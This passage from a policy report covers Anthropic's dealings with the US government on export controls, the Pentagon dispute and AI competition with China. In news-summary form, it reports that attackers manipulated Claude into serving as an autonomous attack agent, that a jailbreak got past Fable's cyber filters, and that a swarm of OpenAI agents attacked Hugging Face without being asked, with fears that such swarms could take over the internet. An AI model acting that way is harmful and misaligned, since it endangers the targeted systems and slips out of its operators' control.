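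Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a case of the kind the company had feared, in which a group manipulated Claude into working as an autonomous attack agent. The group did not need to steal Claude's weights or copy the model. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, although only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. The Chinese embassy called this "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it at the time.

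An ownership rule works on companies that tell the truth about their owners, but it does little to stop 24,000 fraudulent accounts or people who gain access through a third party. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform and obtained a key that gave access to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, closed the route the same day and said that nobody had reached the model weights.

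By May 2026 Anthropic was treating access to computing power and models as part of the same problem as chips. Its paper *2028* (2026), on two possible futures for AI leadership, argued that rivals could get round controls on chip sales by renting American computing power and using fake accounts to distill American models. It called on companies to check customers' identities, watch for abuse and share intelligence on attackers.

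### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Fable has the same weights as the more restricted Mythos 5 but adds filters that block help with cyberattacks, among other things. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

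The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers had to work out its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs under a 2018 law. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment, and according to HSF Kramer (2026) it sent some to Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Commerce's wording when it later withdrew the order supports Rozenshtein's reading, since it refers to licences, BIS and "deemed exports". These occur when someone gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

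This kind of letter was familiar, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters typically named particular buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes, while this one covered everyone who wasn't American.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and users receive only the answers. Rozenshtein set out three ways to read the government's power. If it covers only the weights, it would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees but to hardly any customers. If it also covers dangerous outputs, such as help with cyberattacks, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters don't stop them to justify a complete ban. The broadest reading covers any use of the model. Export rules have not traditionally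 applied to foreigners using American software online, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The House would have had little reason to do so if the law already clearly covered it. No court ruling on this question was found.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's reasons the next day. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon and called the export control a reluctant last step.

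Anthropic had called the weakness narrow in its statement the day before. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable before its release, and none had found a method that unlocked its cyber abilities broadly. The company argued that no frontier developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model.

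According to both accounts there was a weakness, but they differ on how serious it was, and outsiders can't settle that without the evidence. Anthropic's comparison with other models is easier to check. It is also awkward for the government, which reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

There may have been a second reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Both statements could be true. A Chinese breach would explain an order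 about foreigners much better than a jailbreak does, since American criminals can use a jailbreak just as well, but there is little public evidence of a breach.

The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted organisations without a licence. His letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also cleared foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. DW reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security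 risks, deal with them proactively and cooperate with the government.

### Had Anthropic asked for this?

Anthropic had spent more than a year asking the government to decide which foreigners could have the ingredients of frontier AI. It supported the Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights as well as chips. When Representative Haley Stevens wrote in 2025 that Jack Clark had called for stronger controls on weights, Clark did not correct her in his answer, which was about chips and smuggling. The *2028* paper extended the argument to model access a month before the order. Shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay arguing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a dangerous model. Someone who had followed all this could reasonably think that Washington was doing what Anthropic had asked.

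Anthropic's objections resemble Nvidia's. In his CSIS column, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, treats the order as an ordinary case of the trade-off he faced there. He lists satellites, encryption and semiconductors among the products where strict American controls have encouraged foreign alternatives. A French bank that lost Fable overnight has a reason to buy elsewhere, as does a Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's chips.

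But the June order had different targets from Anthropic's proposals. The company wanted to keep chips from China and from countries with a smuggling problem, and the Diffusion Rule placed few restrictions on close allies. The June order treated a British hospital, a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office and the People's Liberation Army the same way. Rozenshtein noted that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness the government was worried about.

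The procedure also differed from what Anthropic had proposed. In his essay, Amodei wanted any decision to block a model to depend on an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic's policy framework calls for safeguards against "overbroad discretion". The company instead received an unpublished letter that applied to it alone and gave no details of the danger. It was already suing the Pentagon over military use of its models, but Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. That would mean the government applied the restrictions before it had those standards.

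The second reading is stronger, because Anthropic can consistently want tight limits on China and a lawful process for blocking unsafe models while objecting to an order that provided neither. Its position on chips is harder to separate from what happened, because the controls it wanted on Nvidia's sales depend on the same broad powers, and BIS had used the same kind of unpublished letter against Nvidia a year earlier. A search found no objection from Anthropic to those letters.

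## Government use of AI and competition with China

Research for this report found no public statement by Sellitto on government use of AI. The closest it found to a statement from him on China is the 2023 paper on confidence-building measures. His colleagues have said far more. They want democracies to build powerful AI before China does and to use it for their own defence. Since September 2026, Amodei has also wanted everyone, including American companies, to build it more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with building it before China does.

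### Why Anthropic wants democracies to lead

After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic named "the need for democracies to keep the lead" as a central subject for the next summit. It expected AI to resemble a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. If that is right, the first government to get such a system would gain something like a second population of scientists, hackers and military planners.

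Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, which has limited how repressive they can be. In its May 2026 paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic said it feared that AI could do much of that work. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also says the People's Liberation Army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

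In June 2025, Clark (2025) told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States had to both win the AI race and make AI safe. He urged federal agencies, especially intelligence agencies, to adopt AI faster. He argued that this would help them respond to threats and help the government understand how AI affects national security.

### Claude in government

Anthropic was already selling to the government. Amodei (2025) listed the main agreements that October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. Federal agencies could get Claude for a nominal $1. Claude also ran on classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir, and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear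 weapons.

In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security and the public sector. Its members included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator; Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator; and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary.

### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of using AI for "any lawful use", a phrase quoted in *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic accepted most military uses but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

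Amodei gave his reasons in a public statement that February. He thought current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a profile of almost anyone.

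The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either thing. It objected to a supplier setting the limits. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and commanders answer to elected officials. A company that can forbid a lawful operation has a power over the military that voters never gave it, and an officer in a crisis can't stop to negotiate with a vendor. This is a serious argument, and Amodei partly accepts it, since he also wants binding public rules for AI. But requiring only that a use be lawful is a weak limit where Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible.

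Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon in late February and demanded unrestricted military use of Claude, according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. A few days later President Trump barred the company from federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei. The designation threatened Anthropic's Pentagon contract and also affected defence contractors that used Claude in their military work.

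The Pentagon's argument supports cancelling a contract much better than it supports a supply-chain designation. Any buyer can turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the designation is meant for a supplier that might secretly sabotage a system, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

Anthropic sued in March 2026. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the contract ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Anthropic while other agencies used Claude. The litigation was still under way in mid-May, when Sherwood News called it "existential" for the company, and no final ruling was found.

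Anthropic's government work continued after the dispute. In September 2026, the Carnegie researchers Leicht and Singer (2026) described the company in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* as one of those still powering the government's adoption of advanced AI. By then Washington had also imposed and withdrawn the June export order on two of Anthropic's models.

Chinese commentators used the affair to present American AI governance as chaotic. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* treats this as propaganda, but propaganda that identifies a real problem. American companies sell their models abroad partly on trust and independence, and foreign customers may wonder how long either would last under pressure from the Pentagon. The problem is especially awkward for Anthropic, which wants the world to adopt American AI on the grounds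 that democratic principles shape it.

### Two futures for 2028

Anthropic published its paper on 2028 while it was still fighting the government in court. The paper assumes that AI able to transform economies and armies will exist by 2028, that compute is the most important ingredient, and that the countries that build the best models will set the rules for everyone.

In the first scenario, the US tightens its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the US leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling cheap AI abroad that runs on older chips.

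Anthropic estimated the US lead in May 2026 as "at least several months". The 12-to-24-month lead in the first scenario is therefore a target, although Sherwood News described it as one the United States "keeps". The second scenario is close to how things stood when the company wrote the paper, so its warning is mostly about letting that situation continue.

Anthropic sees the competition as having four fronts: the quality of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. It considers the first the most important but accepts that China could overcome a deficit there by doing better on the next two. Its proposals follow from this:

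- Stop chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- Make it clear in law that distillation attacks are illegal, and help American companies share information about them.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, a 25-fold gap, and 2 per cent in 2027. The estimate is newer and much less extreme than the one Chhabra gave the Senate, but it leaves out other American chip designers.

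The company also argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This finding is good evidence about refusals, but little evidence about whether American companies can control their own AI agents, which became Amodei's main worry within a few months.

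ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's writing on China to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The charge is partly fair. Anthropic does address the objection that scarcity forces Chinese developers to become more efficient, and sensibly replies that finding better methods takes experiments, which require compute. But it also says that the main voices in China calling the controls futile seem to be officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers". That is a guess about motives, and it doesn't show whether the controls work.

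Whether a 12-to-24-month lead is possible depends on why Chinese models are so close. Anthropic credits Chinese talent but mostly blames evasion of export controls. It cites a federal case over $2.5 billion of diverted servers, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. If evasion is the main reason, the November 2026 rule on remote access should widen the gap over the next year or two. Skill and efficiency probably explain more than Anthropic thinks if the gap stays at a few months despite good enforcement.

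### How a slowdown fits with a race

In May, Anthropic treated the acceleration of AI as a reason to hurry on China policy, but by September Amodei saw it as a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

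He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

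Democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, according to the summary by the education writer Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The present lead of some months is too short for that, but the 12 to 24 months in the 2028 paper would be enough. On this reasoning, chip controls are part of the safety plan because they create the time for a slowdown.

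In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Instead he proposed laws that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

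### Would slowing down help China?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump against the September plan. The title reflects a worry that China would catch up if the United States slowed down and China did not. Beijing rejected a slowdown within days, which gave that worry some support. Trump wasn't interested either, and in December *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported little enthusiasm for the November proposals outside Anthropic.

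Amodei replies that he would never slow down by more than the lead. His actual proposal also looks likely to cause only a short delay. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Lifland expects would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if it lasted. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. But a delay of about two months is shorter than a lead of several months, while the longer delay to office automation might use up most of that lead.

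Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead over China should be measured in compute rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI scientists and more experiments at once. It can also run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. So the United States could slow down now and still move faster later. Parrack notes that this could fail if China pools its compute in one project while American companies compete with each other, or if the export controls break down.

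Anthropic cites a study that estimates an American advantage of about 11 to one if Washington tightens its export controls. The two studies may not count the same chips, but if both are roughly right, tighter controls would only modestly increase the advantage the United States already has.

Distillation also weakens the objection. If Chinese developers stay close by copying American models, as Anthropic says, then slower American progress gives them less to copy. People who are convinced of this should therefore worry less about a modest slowdown. The danger is greater if Chinese laboratories can build strong models without copying, and nobody outside them can be sure how strong their unreleased models are.

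### The charge of a new cold war

Other critics think Anthropic is too hostile to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September warning as "fearmongering". The Decoder had called his June essay on AI policy "Cold War logic in AI clothing", because he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. Asking China to slow down while denying it chips does look, from Beijing, much like an attempt to keep China behind.

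Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading in AI means. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers, and a drone fleet needs minerals and production lines as well as software. A lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. Amodei skips most of these steps when he claims that China could "militarily dominate democracies".

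Bauschard also warns that the race could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to gain a decisive advantage, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI. Anthropic predicts the opposite in its first scenario, where an overwhelming American lead deters aggression. Both effects are possible. Deterrence works best when the weaker side believes it can accept the result, but Anthropic has written much more about how to get ahead than about how to reassure Beijing afterwards.

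Anthropic's main reply is that a close race is more dangerous. When two sides are level, companies release models early to avoid falling behind, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Amodei made a similar argument to ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. Anthropic also argues that China will bargain more seriously with a country that is well ahead. The argument about close races is persuasive but incomplete, because American companies also race each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company whose closest rivals were American.

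### Talking to Beijing

Some of the people most worried about AI think Anthropic seeks too little through diplomacy. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead would allow. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States should, in Lifland's view, resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

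Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and he mentions international coordination only briefly in November. The underlying disagreement is about how long it takes to learn to control AI. A lead can provide a year or two, but only an agreement with China can provide a decade, and export controls may make that agreement harder to get.

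The Toda Peace Institute objects to relying on democracies alone. It wants a UN process on verifying frontier AI and a body with the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Verification is the practical obstacle to all such plans, because neither government will slow down based only on the other's promise. Singer notes that the science of verification is young and nobody yet knows what is technically possible. He also thinks Beijing's refusal may not last, because Chinese companies could start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

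Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety and has taken part in some. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions in Geneva in 2023. Sellitto's job would have made him an obvious choice to attend, but no evidence was found that he did.

It is also unclear whether he signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 people had signed by mid-September. The AI Daily Brief links to the full list, but no coverage of the letter found for this report mentions him.

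In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, an idea from the 2023 paper Sellitto co-wrote. Amodei applauded the move in a footnote to his November essay. Nothing connects Sellitto to the decision. The hotline only helps if the other side answers, a weakness he and his co-authors described in the paper.
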